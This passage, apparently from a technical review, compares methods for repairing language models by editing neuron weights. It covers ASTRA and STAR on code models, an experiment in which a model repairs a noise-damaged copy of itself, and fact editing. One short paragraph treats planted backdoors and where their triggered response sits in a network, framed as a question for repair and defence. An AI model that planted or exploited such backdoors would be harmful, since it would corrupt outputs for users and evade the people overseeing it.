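| OpenCoder-8B | Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B | Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B | Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

ASTRA's score was significantly better than both alternatives in three of the six settings and never significantly worse. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters even with a strong repair method. But it doesn't show that a fuller account of causes gives better repairs, because the lead gradient includes indirect effects and generally did worse than ASTRA's score, which ignores them. Gu and colleagues explain that the score follows the direct path from a neuron to the output, which they also use to calculate the repair.

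The selected neurons also needed smaller changes, typically 7% to 24% of the size of their original weights, compared with 9% to 55% for neurons chosen by the gradient-based rankings. Part of this difference may come from how change is measured, because ASTRA's score tends to be higher for neurons with large outgoing weights, and the same change is a smaller percentage of a larger weight.

The researchers did not test randomly chosen neurons or neurons ranked by ablation, which removes a neuron and lets later layers respond. The experiment therefore cannot show how the interventional rankings from earlier sections would perform with the same solver.

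On the full benchmarks, ASTRA solved 66.7% of tasks on average, compared with 20.1% for the original models and 48.4% for STAR, the strongest of three other methods. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced STAR, which selects layers by disabling each one and measuring the increase in error. It then selects neurons within those layers by activation times gradient and adjusts their weights over several rounds.

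On a third of the tasks, STAR solved about 46% on average, ASTRA's equations solved 53.4% with neurons ranked by the error gradient, and the complete method solved 64.7%. This suggests that ASTRA's choice of neurons accounts for about 11 points of its advantage over STAR, though just over half of that gain came from the Python tasks with OpenCoder-8B. The way ASTRA calculates the new weights mattered even more. Correcting tokens one at a time instead of jointly lowered the result by 34.2 points, and aiming for a lead of 1 point instead of 5 lowered it by 31.4.

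ASTRA starts each repair from the original model, so the 66.7% does not measure how well one model would work after hundreds of repairs. Single repairs had small side effects on the two larger models, but they made the smallest model's programs for unrelated problems 4.1% less similar to the correct ones.

ASTRA also changed different layers from the fact-editing methods. It never selected a layer in the first 58% of a model's depth, while Park and Jo found that edits to facts worked best in the early and middle layers. The tasks differ, but both sets of results suggest that edits can add new information to a model at many depths.

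### A damaged matrix

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They damaged a copy of a 27-billion-parameter language model by overwriting eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise. The noise had 200 times the normal spread of the matrix's weights. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy by writing and running code. The researchers told it only that some values were corrupt, and did not let it use gradients or see the original weights.

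The model's first guess, based on activations, was that the damage lay in the earliest layers. After repairs there failed, it compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in any other. Its final repair capped every weight at 15 times the median, both in the damaged matrix and in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10. Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 new mathematics problems:

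| Matrices changed in the damaged copy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The 19 others only | 1 |
| All 20 | 66 |
| The damaged matrix only | 110 |
| Undamaged model, for comparison | 117 |

Changing only the cause of the failure restored almost all of the lost performance, while changing the other matrices as well made the result much worse. Both the success of the repair and the damage it did therefore depended on locating the cause accurately.

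The repair made the eight rows small enough not to overwhelm the rest of the network, but their new values had essentially no correlation with the original ones. The rows' combined size was 3.85 in the undamaged model and 825 before the repair, and capping reduced it to 39.7.

The comparison with the other 19 matrices is less demanding than it looks. They all come before layer 30, so they could not remove noise that entered the network later. The repair also applied the same cap to them instead of searching for values that might compensate for the damage. A fairer test would use an optimiser to repair the damaged matrix, an earlier one and a later one separately, changing the same number of weights in each.

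The experiment does not test a ranking of neurons either. The damaged rows receive signals from every neuron in the layer, and the model found them by looking for unusual weights. Faults from ordinary training are rarely so obvious in the weights.

### When the cause is also the best place to change

These cases differ partly in how much behaviour a repair has to change. Editing one fact only requires changing the answers to a few related prompts, and a suitable change to almost any layer can do that. The damaged matrix disrupted every answer, so a repair elsewhere would have to cancel the noise on every input, which is far harder than removing it at its source.

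It also matters whether the network would behave correctly once the fault was removed. The damaged copy kept nearly all of the original network intact, so suppressing the noise was enough. An outdated code model, however, has to learn an interface that it has never used reliably. Gu and colleagues found that successful repairs made the selected neurons write in new directions and hardly strengthened or weakened what they already wrote. The neurons that produced the old answer aren't necessarily better suited than others to producing the new one.

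However, removing an unwanted behaviour does not always require changing its cause. For example, Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not show which layer was best to edit when erasing a fact. An editor can make "Spain" less likely by changing the layers that supply the answer or by adding a signal against it elsewhere. The second repair leaves the original association in place, so a differently worded prompt may still bring it out.

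Backdoors lie between these cases. Attackers plant them, and one trigger affects many inputs, but training can spread the response over several neurons, which may also contribute to correct outputs. The best neurons to change then depend on how active each neuron is on clean inputs as well as on its effect when the trigger is present.

Fan and colleagues' paper also includes a fault that nobody planted. The undamaged model often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. In one session, it compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and found the largest differences in the late layers. Edits there mostly made its performance worse, but an edit at layer 8, where the difference was smaller, raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session, the model changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a particular type, and accuracy rose to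 63.8%. This was the most successful repair of the natural fault, whereas the damaged copy needed a change to one matrix.
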